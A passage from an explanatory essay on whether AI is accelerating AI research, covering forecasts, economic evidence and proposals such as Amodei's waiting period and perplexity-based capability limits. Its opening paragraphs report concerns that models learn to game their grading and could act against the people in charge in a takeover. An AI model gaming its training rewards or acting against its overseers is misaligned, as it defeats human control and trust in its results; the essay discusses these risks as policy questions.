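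Several people shortened their forecasts after METR's assessment appeared. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating that as the expected outcome. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

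METR's figures support the first half of that argument, about speed. A takeover would also require AI systems to act against the people in charge and those people to fail to stop them, and no measurement of research pace can show how likely that is. The risk of a takeover could also be high without an intelligence explosion, because a system can be hard to control even if it isn't improving itself.

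### Why the economy is a poor guide

Smith is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that it is the right thing to argue about. In his preface to Naam's article, he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not it improves explosively before then. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026), he is puzzled that so little has changed so far. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had worked on for 87 years. Yet people still commuted to work and sat in front of computers, and the United States employed slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade earlier.

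In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital with a better diagnostic model still has to train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganize its work. Kapoor and his coauthors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

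In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money for data centres goes on imports, so even such a large boom adds little to American output. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

These figures don't rule out very fast research inside AI companies, which employ too few people for a change in their productivity to show up in national statistics. If 5,000 researchers became ten times as productive, their extra output would equal the work of 45,000 people. In a country with about 160 million workers, that would add less than 0.03% to the total. The wider benefits come only after the company has released a better model and customers have learned to use it.

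Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake of treating economic growth as evidence that AI is improving AI. If output had grown by 3% instead of 0.3%, most of the growth might still have come from spending on construction and chips. Economic figures are good evidence of what the technology has done for the public, but finding out whether AI is speeding up AI research requires evidence from inside the companies.

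### Proposals to slow the loop down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration in research. As Cotra summarizes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

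In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it.

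Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules they helped write.

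The wait would lengthen each round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time. If a round takes four months, adding 90 days cuts the number of rounds a year from 3 to about 1.7. If AI later shortened a round to two weeks, the same wait would cut the number from 26 to about 3.5. So the rule would matter most in the fastest kind of explosion, where people would otherwise have the least time to find and fix problems. It would do little to slow improvements that don't involve a much stronger model, and a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements.

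To enforce such a rule, regulators would need a measure of how strong a model is. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan is right about the first point, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made models much better at solving problems, and perplexity registers little of that gain. A limit based on perplexity would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without bringing them to the limit.
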